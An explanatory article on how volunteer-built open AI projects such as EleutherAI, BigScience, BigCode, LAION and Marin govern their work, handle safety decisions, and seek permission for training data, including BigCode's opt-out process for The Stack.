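# Safety norms in volunteer-built open AI model projects

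## What are volunteer-built open model projects?

In a volunteer-built open model project, people from many institutions and countries make an AI model or a dataset together and publish it for anyone to download. The project does not pay most of its participants. Researchers call such projects "grassroots." Several of the best known began between 2020 and 2022, when a few companies were training large language models and keeping most of them private.

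Few of these groups own the computers they need. They rely on a sponsor (a company, non-profit or public body that supplies staff, money or computing) and a host (the website where people download the finished files). The host is usually Hugging Face, a company that has also sponsored two of the largest projects.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. The pieces, or tokens, can be words, parts of words or single characters. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text x of T tokens as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it:

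p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives real text a high probability. The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Developers start by assembling a training corpus, the text, code or images from which the model learns. Their first safety decisions are whose work to use, whether to ask the owners, and which illegal or private material to remove. Mistakes are hard to undo after training, because every document has slightly changed the model's weights and its effect can't simply be deleted.

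Pre-training comes next and takes the most computing. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that StarCoderBase, a model that writes computer code, took 320,256 hours of chip time, or about 26 days on 512 chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

Developers then tune the base model into an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People write example answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. People then rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Someone must also make a safety decision by telling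 the writers and rankers what a good answer to a dangerous or abusive request looks like.

Before release, developers test the model. They choose which harms to test for and how bad a result must be for them to withhold the model. Then they decide whether to publish it, who may download it, and which uses the licence forbids.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet. OpenAI did this with code-cushman-001, the code model that StarCoder's makers set out to match. Hosting a model lets a company see how people use it, correct it quickly or switch it off.

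Open weights are files, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine without contacting its makers. They can also train it further however they like, including to reduce whatever caution the makers trained into it. If the makers discover a fault, they can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from the host, but they cannot change or delete copies that people have already downloaded. The same holds for datasets. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, makes people who download its training data agree to update their copies to the latest usable version, but it relies on them to do so.

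Copies of open models also multiply as people download them, alter them and upload the new versions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Meta employee's estimate that the company's Llama models and their derivatives had been downloaded 650 million times, and that people had uploaded some 60,000 altered versions. Most grassroots models have far fewer users than Llama, but their copies spread in the same way.

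### The main projects

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Its members released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text corpus, at the end of that year, and then a series of language models up to GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges money and computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI company Stability AI, among others. The group became a non-profit institute in 2023.

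BigScience was a fixed-term workshop that ran from May 2021 to July 2022, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). It produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on 46 human and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face coordinated it, and two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, provided time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

BigCode applied BigScience's approach to computer code. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched it in September 2022. Its participants published The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte corpus of permissively licensed code, and then the StarCoder model in May 2023. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the second generation of both, released in February 2024.

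LAION, a German non-profit association, is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion pairs of images and captions. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, and two people he had met on a chat server started work after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E in January 2021. According to *LAION Roars*, volunteers assembled the dataset for roughly $10,000, and the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen were trained on LAION's data. The cost was low because LAION automated the work, drawing the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtering them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

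LAION also started OpenAssistant in 2022 to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked messages in 35 languages. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages, about 8,600 of them machine-generated. The Decoder lists Hugging Face, Stability AI and two smaller companies among the backers. According to the European Open Source AI Index, one of the resulting assistants was a tuned version of EleutherAI's Pythia. One project's choices about its training data could therefore affect another project's product.

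Aya, from the non-profit research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, did similar work for languages that most developers neglect. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports that 2,997 collaborators in 119 countries contributed 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, though the companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), reports 110 countries. The team used the pairs to tune mT5, a Google model, into an assistant covering 101 languages.

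Masakhane is a research collective for African languages. Its members make datasets, translation systems and tests, and they train newcomers. SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit foundation, collects Polish text and makes the Bielik models, which it trained with help from Poland's Cyfronet supercomputing centre.

### Five types of open model project

Grassroots models are hard to tell from company models on a download page. Linåker and colleagues sorted projects into five types by who organised the work. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes, and asked how outsiders could join, why people took part and how the group coordinated itself.

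| Type | Examples in the study | Grassroots? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led by one company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | No |
| Led by one research institute | OLMo (United States), SEA-LION (Singapore), Aquila (China) | No |
| Led by several organisations under a research grant | OpenGPT-X (Germany) | No |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik, Aya | Yes |
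| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Yes |

The distinction between the last two rows is not sharp. Linåker and colleagues list Aya under non-profit sponsors in their results but name Cohere as its sponsoring company in their discussion. Either classification is defensible for a project sponsored by a company's non-profit arm. Their sample did not include BigCode, LAION or OpenAssistant. By the same test, BigCode would be grouped with BigScience, and LAION with EleutherAI. OpenAssistant had both a non-profit parent and several company backers.

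How the researchers chose their sample limits how far their findings generalise. They started from the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face whose base models other people had adapted more than 100 times. Community-driven projects were missing from this list, so the researchers added EleutherAI, BigScience, Masakhane and SpeakLeash from their own knowledge of the field. The grassroots cases are therefore well-known projects, and those that collapsed early had little chance of being included. The interviewees were developers describing their own work, and one of the four researchers was employed at Hugging Face, which sponsored one of the projects and hosts them all.

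Linåker and colleagues find it striking that safety is "largely absent" from their interview findings, apart from copyright and data licensing. This is weak evidence that the projects neglected safety, because the interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance, and developers who aren't asked about safety may well not bring it up. Evidence of what the projects did about safety has to come from their own papers, licences and release notes, and from people who later examined their data.

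### What "volunteer" can mean

People can volunteer their labour, their data or their computers, and most projects run on a mixture.

The most familiar volunteer-built projects rely on donated labour, though paid staff also do much of the work. Over 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, identify only 308 participants with at least one traced contribution. Between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time. At BigCode, the sponsors' employees did the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers contributed at least as much time. The project also paid crowd workers $39,000 to label data. BigCode generally expected applicants to belong to a research organisation, so its typical volunteer was a professional employed elsewhere.

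Volunteers also leave or fail to finish their work. Phang and colleagues describe EleutherAI members who lost interest in a project, delivered late or never delivered. Masakhane hired a community manager because the volunteers doing that job kept leaving. Some work is also hard to divide among many people. A SpeakLeash developer told Linåker and colleagues that a small internal team did most of the training because few people in Poland had the expertise and involving 300 people would have been inefficient. A project with thousands of members may have only a few who can inspect or change the model.

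Donated data is rarer. OpenAssistant's contributors typed their messages into a website knowing that the results would become public, and Aya's contributors wrote theirs for the project. Volunteers collected LAION-5B, and a ServiceNow team collected the code for The Stack in the months before BigCode's official launch. The photographers and programmers whose work went into these two datasets had not volunteered it, so a dataset from a volunteer project does not necessarily come with the agreement of the people whose work it contains.

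Donated computing has mostly come from institutions. A few projects train on machines that individual volunteers own, but BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer, and EleutherAI trained its models on hardware from companies. Donated computing can come with a deadline. Akiki and colleagues explain that a project should set rules for handling data before it looks for sources, and prepare and analyze the data afterward. Jean Zay's availability set the deadline for BigScience's corpus, so the working groups did much of this in parallel, with what the paper calls "more or less success depending on the aspects".

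### Where the projects stand in late 2026

Grassroots models were once among the largest that anyone could download. GPT-NeoX-20B was briefly the biggest open language model, BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, and StarCoder matched or beat code-cushman-001 on a range of coding tests. Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek now publish weights too, and OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models. None of the eight projects has a model that rivals the leading companies' in general ability. In an October 2026 report based on 36 interviews, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center found that training at the largest scale remains concentrated, but that there are working alternatives nearly everywhere else in the field.

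Many grassroots developers have responded by adapting company models. SpeakLeash built Bielik on weights from the French company Mistral. Masakhane members helped tune Llama for 20 African languages, and one of them told Linåker and colleagues that the tuned model beat the original on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge. Adapting a model is cheaper than training one from scratch, but it changes which safety decisions a project can make. Meta or Mistral has already chosen the original training data, so the volunteers decide only the tuning, the tests and the terms of release.

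Two of the eight, EleutherAI and LAION, are clearly active. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Now that large models are easy to obtain, it has moved from releasing them towards studying them. Its current work includes safeguards meant to keep working even if someone downloads a model and trains it further. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* award gives LAION 4.56 million node hours on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer over 12 months from March 2026. Even if each node counted as a single chip, that would be 14 times the computing used for StarCoderBase. LAION will use it to generate training data for other people's models.

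BigScience and OpenAssistant have finished; OpenAssistant's developers say so in a notice that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The evidence of activity at the other four is older. BigCode's StarCoder2 dates from early 2024. Masakhane and SpeakLeash were active when Linåker and colleagues spoke to them, and Aya's organisers, now called Cohere Labs, had built a website to collect more language data after the first release. The finished projects' models are still in use. Developers kept adding languages to BLOOM after most of BigScience's work had ended, and one of them turned it into a multilingual chat program.

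## Who makes the decisions in a project of volunteers?

Volunteers can turn down a task or leave, so the organisers of a grassroots project can't direct them as an employer would. Someone still has to decide what goes into the training corpus, which tests to run and when to start training. BigScience, BigCode and EleutherAI each handled this differently, but in all three a small core group, mostly employees of a sponsor or of the project itself, made the final decisions on matters that affected everyone. Marin, a younger project that started at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its plans and results as it works.

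| Project | Who can take part | Who can start a piece of work | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigScience | People the organisers invited, then anyone who answered an open call | Participants, by forming a working group | Hugging Face's chief scientific officer |
| BigCode | Professional researchers with time to commit | Participants, if the steering committee approves | The steering committee |
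| EleutherAI | Anyone who joins its chat server | Any member | The core team for shared tools, the people doing the work for other projects |
| Marin | Anyone willing to work through its public GitHub pages | A contributor who files an experiment plan | Reviewers for each experiment, staff for the largest training runs |

### BigScience: consensus, with a company in charge

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between people at Hugging Face, GENCI and IDRIS about what researchers could do with the Jean Zay supercomputer. The group quickly settled on training a language model with around 100 billion weights, according to Akiki and colleagues. Volunteers who joined later could influence how the model was built, but the founders had already decided to build one.

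The organisers first sent 200 to 300 personal invitations. They wrote to national libraries, advocacy groups and universities beyond their own contacts while the project's approach could still change. An open call then attracted around 1,000 people.

Participants joined working groups, each of which had a few chairs and handled one aspect of the project, such as the model's design, its data sources or its carbon footprint. The organisers began with ten groups. Participants could propose others, and the number grew to 30. People could belong to several groups, and the chairs of all the groups held biweekly calls to keep each other informed.

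The groups made decisions by consensus. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) explains that participants kept talking until they had dealt with all major objections, even if not everyone agreed. Objections counted if they came from people whom the decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise. This stops one determined person from blocking a project of a thousand, but someone has to judge which objections are major. When several groups disagreed, for example over the project's timetable, the chairs usually talked until they reached consensus. In a few cases they asked a core organiser to decide.

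Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held final authority despite the consensus rule. They also found that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, so the company controlled the project's access to the one resource it couldn't do without. It is unclear how often the company used its authority to settle disputes.

The two accounts of BigScience also differ on how many Hugging Face employees worked on it. Linåker and colleagues, who give the figure of 12 to 45 full-time workers, say that most of the company's staff took part. Akiki and colleagues mention only two employees, a full-time and a part-time technical programme manager. They probably count only the people who managed the project, since they also say that the company often added resources when a deadline approached. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging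 Face, doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without the company's help.

### The BigScience ethical charter

The participants wrote an ethical charter to guide the working groups. It has five core values:

- **Inclusivity:** people should feel that they belong, as well as being free from discrimination.
- **Diversity:** the project should involve different cultures, scientific fields and organisations.
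- **Reproducibility:** other researchers should be able to repeat the work and check its conclusions.
- **Openness:** researchers from anywhere should be able to join, and the results should be available to them.
- **Responsibility:** contributors answer, individually and together, for the social and environmental effects of their work.

The charter treats these five as intrinsic values, worth having for their own sake. Extrinsic values, which the project could replace over time, are means to the intrinsic ones. For example, working across disciplines was a means to inclusivity, and covering many languages was a means to diversity.

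The drafters began with a shared document in which participants suggested values. People had strong feelings about the definitions, so months of biweekly meetings followed, alternating with written comments. Few participants joined in until there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law revised the text, and the project adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire left less room for discussing individual points, but it reached people who had no time for the meetings.

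Jernite and colleagues explain that the drafters based the charter on the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict. They chose it over utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics because they saw each of those as working towards a single definition of values. Choosing harmony made it easier for people from dozens of countries to agree. But the charter does not rank its values, so it gives little help when two of them conflict. Publishing a model that some people will misuse, for instance, serves openness but goes against responsibility. In the charter, BigScience promised to release its results openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model", but did not explain how much risk would be too much. For uses it could not foresee, it referred readers to the model's licence and documentation.

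Enforcement was also loose. Members were accountable for following the charter, and anyone who disagreed with a value had a right to object "at appropriate times and places". But the charter named no person or committee to hear complaints and set no penalty for a breach. It could influence working groups that wanted guidance, but there was little recourse if a group ignored it.

### BigCode: a steering committee as last resort

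BigCode had a more formal structure than BigScience from the start, and more was settled before volunteers joined. A research collaboration agreement between ServiceNow and Hugging Face covered which code to collect, which kinds of model to train and which tests to build. Hughes and colleagues add that BigCode already had a technical target before it was announced, which was to build a model with 12 billion weights that would match OpenAI's Codex. Volunteers could still change the details, and the final model had 15.5 billion weights.

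Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit. Everyone who joined had to follow a code of conduct and understand the project's rules on intellectual property. Members could then join any working group or task force. If no group covered a topic they wanted to study, they could propose a new one and lead it with the steering committee's approval.

BigCode's steering committee set the research strategy and oversaw every working group. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, supported by a core team that began with three people from each company. Participants tried to settle disagreements among themselves first. If they failed, the head of the working group led a discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie only as a last resort.

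This arrangement had a safety advantage over BigScience's, because a volunteer who thought the project was about to make a mistake knew where to object and who would rule on the objection. Its weakness was that the two people at the top worked for the companies paying for the model. BigCode had no independent body to which a volunteer could appeal.

### EleutherAI: self-organised projects and a core team

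EleutherAI had no formal membership when Phang and colleagues described it in 2022. Anyone could join its server on Discord, a chat platform, and read almost every channel. A member with an idea usually tried some experiments alone, recruited volunteers if the results looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power. Nobody had to approve the idea before work began, but a project that needed many chips eventually had to request them.

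The core team keeps much tighter control of GPT-NeoX, its software for training language models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, its software for testing them. A member of the team told Linåker and colleagues that dozens of groups use GPT-NeoX in production and thousands use the Harness, so a careless change could break other people's work. The team listens to suggestions, but "we are the decision makers". Control over the Harness also matters for safety, because researchers can't compare two models' results if someone has changed the test in between. When the staff are too busy to run an official project, they sometimes ask the volunteer who suggested it to take charge.

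SpeakLeash divides decisions in a similar way. Its founders make the critical decisions about training the Bielik models, while members of its Discord server run other projects, such as adapting the models for education. The server has about 100 active members and more than 3,500 passive ones.

EleutherAI's openness lets outsiders spot problems early. Phang and colleagues contrast EleutherAI with BigScience, which held its discussions on an invitation-only Slack, and with LAION, which did much of its research on a private server until the work was ready to show. They also consider EleutherAI more involved than either group in AI safety, particularly in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They are judging their own organisation, but EleutherAI did run an alignment reading group and publish technical articles on alignment.

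The same openness makes it hard to contain dangerous information. EleutherAI weighed the risks of its major releases, but Phang and colleagues concede that the group could not examine every public conversation as carefully. It relied on members to behave responsibly. Such a norm works best among people who know each other, but anyone could join the server.

### Marin: research in public view

Marin goes further by making its research process public as well as its conversations. Marin's guidelines for contributors set out the steps for each experiment:

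1. A contributor opens an issue, a public discussion page on GitHub, and describes the planned change, how to measure its effect and what result to expect.
2. The contributor submits the code for review, with the results of a very small trial run and an estimate of what the full experiment would cost.
3. Reviewers check the code and the trial results.
4. If they approve, the full experiment goes ahead, and the contributor adds the results to the original page.

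Writing down the expected result first makes it harder to present a lucky outcome as a success or to leave out a failure. Marin's developers took the same approach with a model of 535 billion weights and publicly predicted its score on a standard test before training finished. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the main training run ended on 5 November 2026.

An outsider can therefore find out when Marin's developers made a decision and what evidence they had, which is much harder for BigScience. However, the guidelines do not ask contributors or reviewers to consider whether an experiment could cause harm. The required checks cover whether the code works and what the run will cost. The maintainers eventually want an AI agent to help enforce the guidelines, but the guidelines contain no safety rule for it to enforce.

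Marin has also become less dependent on volunteers. It joined the non-profit Open Athena in 2025. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten in about a year. Google donated the computing for Marin's early models. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife provided the computing for the largest, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, calls Marin "an open development lab funded by a non-profit", which now fits better than "grassroots project".

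### How many people really take part?

The number of people who join a project is a poor guide to how many shape its model. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to its published work from only 365 of them, or about 30%. (The figure of 308 given earlier comes from the same paper's map of where contributors lived.) The count of 365 may understate how many people had influence, because it might leave out someone who argued about the charter for months.

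The organisers surveyed participants at the end of BigScience and received 24 replies, from 2% of those registered. Nobody who replied ruled out joining a similar project, and almost 70% said they would. People who had lost interest months earlier were probably less likely to answer, so the survey can't show whether most participants felt listened to. The criticisms may be more informative, since they came from people who liked the project enough to reply. Respondents rated communication between working groups much lower than communication within them, and those who joined late had trouble navigating the many groups and channels.

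BigCode had 675 participants in May 2023, including guest experts who had joined a discussion without applying to the project. Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave at least as much time in total as the sponsors' six full-time jobs. That minimum averages less than half an hour a week for each of some 600 volunteers. A few of them no doubt did far more and many did almost nothing, but a typical participant could not have followed the project closely enough to question its main decisions. The sponsors' employees could follow it that closely because it was their job.

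### Why BigScience never became a legal entity

BigScience participants discussed several times whether to turn the project into an organisation that could raise money and hire people. They never did, partly because the organisation would have taken too long to set up before the project ended.

Staying informal made it easier to join. Researchers at companies could take part as individuals without much involvement from their employers, whereas joining an official consortium would have required their managers' approval. Akiki and colleagues believe this might have reduced enthusiasm for the project. But the informality put off some companies because their legal departments wanted to know exactly what their employees were joining.

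It also meant that BigScience had no money of its own. It couldn't pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing, such as fees for licensed material, so the project depended on people's motivation and spare time. This is a serious limit on safety work, because reading disturbing text or checking thousands of records for personal information is tedious, and few people will do it for long unpaid. For BigCode, Hugging Face paid crowd workers to label personal information in the project's code. A project without its own legal entity can still get such work done if a sponsor pays, but the sponsor then decides which safety work to fund.

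### Are committees worth the trouble?

A member of EleutherAI's core team told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience "was done by committee" and that this was not a great way to run a research project. It took a great deal of work and time. The team member argued that when a decision has to guide dozens of people, a committee ends up looking for a compromise, which may satisfy everyone a little without being the best choice. Some of BigScience's own participants seem to have had similar concerns. Most of those who suggested changes in the survey wanted more steering, more funding or a chance to join earlier.

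Akiki and colleagues accept that a few modelling groups and the engineering group could have trained a multilingual model, with some help to filter OSCAR, an existing collection of web text. But this much smaller project would have dropped most of the work on ethics, law and data governance, which was the reason for starting BigScience. The wider membership made that work possible by bringing in expertise that few engineering teams could have called on. In January 2022, for example, 30 legal scholars spent a week answering the working groups' questions about privacy, copyright and illegal content in nine jurisdictions.

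EleutherAI's objection concerns how a large group reaches a decision, while BigScience's defence concerns who should be in the group, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A project can consult widely and still let one person or a small committee decide, which is roughly what BigCode did. It published StarCoder a little over seven months after the project launched, whereas BigScience took more than a year to release BLOOM. BigCode had advantages, since its model was less than a tenth the size of BLOOM and its organisers had learned from BigScience. Still, the comparison suggests that a project can include lawyers and ethicists without requiring consensus on everything.

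Akiki and colleagues found that the more connected questions they tried to answer together, the harder it became to schedule the work, because some groups could not finish until others had. They recommend that future projects appoint programme managers early and give them substantial resources.

### Safety work when time runs out

The availability of the Jean Zay supercomputer set BigScience's deadline, so groups that should have worked one after another worked in parallel. This left little time to analyse the data, find what the rules for handling it had missed, and improve them. Tasks that didn't depend on a finished corpus, such as drafting the charter, were easier to protect from the time pressure.

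In *Social Context of LLMs*, the first article in the series, the organisers wrote that they had not tried to answer every question in the time available (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022). They aimed to make progress and leave tools that later projects could use. BigCode did build on BigScience's work, but a later project can't repair a model that has already finished training.

More flexible access to computing can let developers correct mistakes. Late in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, Marin's team discovered that material from a maths dataset had contaminated its data. The team cleaned the data and repeated the final stage of training (Google Open Source Blog, *Training Marin 32B*, 2025). A project that had used up its allocation on a public supercomputer might have been unable to fix the same mistake.

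### What happens when volunteers leave

EleutherAI and Masakhane both struggled to keep volunteers, though Phang and colleagues note that EleutherAI was lucky to have well-known projects that attracted people. Safety checks seldom have that appeal, so volunteers are likely to neglect them first when they lose interest.

Marin nearly ran out of people in the summer of 2025, when students graduated or went away, leaving one full-time engineer and a few doctoral students who helped when their dissertations allowed. The engineer kept the 32-billion-weight model's training going while working mostly on other Marin projects. The 2025 article on Google's blog presents this as proof that small teams can train serious models. But Hall later said that one person was "actually not enough" to look after a large run on borrowed hardware, and that Hall couldn't take a holiday then without staying in contact.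 By the time Marin started its 535-billion-weight model in August 2026, it had enough staff to manage the launch while Hall was away and then ill. A project with only one person watching the training has nobody to question that person's decisions or take over the safety checks if that person leaves.

Some safety work also continues after the volunteers have finished. People report faults in a published model, ask for their data to be removed or find an unexpected harmful use. BigScience's charter gave working groups a part in overseeing how people used its models and datasets. But BigScience held its last workshop in May 2022, about six weeks before it released BLOOM. Several groups carried on for a while, mainly to finish their work or discuss new ideas, but their members had no obligation to stay. BigScience had no legal entity that could hire replacements, so any lasting oversight depended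 on Hugging Face or on volunteers who still had time.

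## Whose permission do they seek for data taken from the web?

OpenAssistant and Aya had little trouble getting permission for the messages they collected, because contributors wrote them for the project. This kind of opt-in system, in which a project uses data only after its owner agrees, is much harder to run for a corpus of several terabytes, which contains the work of millions of people, most of whom the project can't identify, let alone contact.

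The projects that needed web data did not seek permission from every owner. BigScience planned to choose its sources and sign agreements with the institutions that held them. EleutherAI, whose first corpus included a large set of pirated books, moved to text that anyone may reuse. BigCode collected code under permissive licences and let owners opt out. LAION collected links to images on public web pages without asking anyone's permission.

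### BigScience planned agreements but still needed a web crawl

BigScience trained BLOOM on a 1.6-terabyte corpus called ROOTS. Under the project's data governance plan, a provider such as a library or publisher would sign an agreement with a host, an institution that stores the data. The host would then give researchers access on terms the provider had accepted.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers assembled the text. They began with a catalogue, made at hackathons run with Masakhane, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI, where people listed and described text collections in languages they knew. This produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Other participants gathered Arabic resources and proposed 456 websites, so that the English, Spanish and Chinese text would come from more parts of the world.

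The volunteers copied pages from 614 web domains out of 18 snapshots that Common Crawl had archived in 2020 and 2021, rather than getting them from the sites' owners. After cleaning and merging, these pages made up 147 of the 517 datasets then in the corpus. Someone who knew the language chose each site because they thought it worth having, and the owner may never have heard of BigScience.

These chosen sources supplied 62% of ROOTS, or about one terabyte. The other 38% came from OSCAR, the existing collection of web text. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for adding it. Earlier large models had relied heavily on web crawls, so BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them without this kind of data. The chosen sources also fell about a third short of the text the project needed to make the best use of its computing time.

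The 38% figure understates how much of ROOTS came from crawling the web. Besides the archived websites, the chosen sources included WuDao, a Chinese web corpus that supplied a significant part of the Chinese text. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that using crawled data conflicted with the project's commitment to consent. They say it is "next to impossible" to identify the individual contributors and ask for their consent.

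It is unclear how many providers signed an agreement, if any did. In describing how volunteers obtained the text, Laurençon and colleagues mention hackathons, downloads and archived copies but no signed contracts. They were still working out how to release each part of the corpus after BLOOM had been trained on it. In the meantime, they offered a large subset through gated access, which required downloaders to commit to the BigScience charter. An agreement reached at that stage could still have limited who downloaded a provider's text, but it would have come too late to keep the text out of BLOOM's training data.

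A bug in the filter undid a careful choice about the code in ROOTS, leaving only code under the GPL, the best-known copyleft licence. Copyleft lets anyone reuse code, but people who distribute an adapted version must use the same licence. BigCode later excluded such code on purpose, because copyleft programmers had objected strongly to AI companies using their work.

### EleutherAI's change from the Pile to the Common Pile

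EleutherAI built the Pile from 22 smaller datasets. Laurençon and colleagues single it out for its documentation, which covers the licensing of its parts and whether authors had consented, which they often hadn't. Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate file-sharing site, caused the most trouble. In 2023, writers learned that their books were in it, and the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the website hosting Books3 to take it down. By then it had been public for almost three years, and companies had trained models on it.

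EleutherAI's openness about its training data helped the writers discover that their books had been used. A developer that keeps its data private can use the same books with much less risk that the writers will find out. The dispute therefore gave other developers a reason to publish less about their data, which would leave writers worse off.

EleutherAI helped to build a corpus that it could publish with less legal risk. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, about ten times the size of the Pile. Nine of the paper's 27 authors list EleutherAI as an affiliation, and others come from the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere.

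To find out whether such text is good enough, the team trained two models with seven billion weights, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, Llama 1 and Llama 2, which had used similar amounts of computing. A project can therefore make a respectable small model without unlicensed text, but the result doesn't show that a much larger model could keep up with today's best.

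An open licence is a real but loose form of permission. The author gave it to everyone in advance, often years before anyone trained language models on web text. It is also invalid if the person who attached it didn't own the work. Still, the Common Pile has a better claim than ROOTS to have permission from the people who wrote its text, even though BigScience's original plan for ROOTS was more ambitious.

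### How a programmer gets code out of The Stack

BigCode also began by checking licences. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *The Stack* that they listed 220.9 million repositories, the folders in which programmers keep their projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and managed to download 137.4 million. Software then searched each one for a licence and found none in more than 80%. Publishing code without a licence doesn't give others permission to reuse it, so BigCode left those repositories out. It also excluded copyleft code. For the 30 programming languages in the first release, these exclusions cut the data from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1.

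BigCode gave up better test results to respect the terms of programmers' licences. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models, with 350 million weights each, on different selections of Python code. Models trained only on permissively licensed code could match the published test results of comparable models from OpenAI and Salesforce, but a model trained on code under all licences beat those results by a large margin.

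The filter also let in some code that wasn't permissively licensed. BigCode first classed three weak copyleft licences as permissive, and removed the files only after someone pointed out the error. Those files made up less than 0.5% of the Python code, so the team didn't repeat its experiments. A harder problem is that programmers sometimes copy restricted code into a project with a permissive licence. The filter then accepts the file because the new project's licence is permissive. BigCode asked users to report such cases.

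A licence chosen before code models existed is weak evidence that the code's owner wants to help train one. So in November 2022, a few weeks after releasing The Stack, BigCode launched a lookup tool called "Am I in The Stack". It lets programmers check which of their repositories are in the dataset. If there are any, it gives them a link to request removal through GitHub, which takes two clicks for someone already logged in.

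BigCode then checks automatically that the request is genuine, by comparing the GitHub username on the request with the name of the repository's owner. A project with few staff can manage this check, and it stops strangers from removing other people's work. But it means that only the owner can use the form. Someone who wrote half the code in another person's repository can't, although BigCode also provides an email address for reporting code with the wrong licence or attribution.

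Code that people ask BigCode to remove stays in The Stack until BigCode publishes the next version. BigCode keeps a list of approved requests so that the code doesn't return later. According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode removed the first batch in version 1.1, on 1 December 2022. Version 1.2 followed on 20 March 2023, without the code of people who had asked by February. In that version, BigCode also applied the opt-out to 54 gigabytes of GitHub issues. BigCode trained StarCoder on version 1.2, and 44 people had opted out by the time it prepared the training data.

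The first version of the form asked people why they wanted to opt out. Some thought that BigCode should have asked first, or that it was unfair to use their code without paying. Others worried that someone might trace a model's faulty output back to them and hold them liable. Some thought their code was too poor for a model to learn from, and some had left personal information in it.

### Copies and trained models

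A programmer who opts out may still have code in The Stack, because permissive licences allow other people to copy it into their own repositories. BigCode keeps a file if at least one repository containing it has a permissive licence, so removing the original repository doesn't remove the file if another such repository has a copy. The 137.4 million repositories contained 51.8 billion files but only 5.3 billion different ones, so each file appeared almost ten times on average. BigCode could have searched for exact copies of everything an owner withdrew, but some of those copies belong to people who were entitled to make them and may want to keep them in the dataset.

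Opting out also does nothing to models that BigCode has already trained. A request made in April 2023 could remove someone's code from a later dataset but not from StarCoder. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, the day before StarCoder's release. Downloaders had agreed to update their copies, but a company that has finished training a model has little reason to look for a new version. An opt-out is therefore most useful in the short period between a dataset's announcement and the first training run, which lasted about three months for StarCoder.

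### Has BigCode kept updating The Stack?

BigCode planned to publish an update every three months, with some flexibility if it received more or fewer requests. Version 1.2 came three and a half months after version 1.1, but the next major version, The Stack v2, followed eleven months later, in February 2024. BigCode may have made smaller removals in between without announcing a new version, but there is no clear evidence that the three-monthly updates continued.

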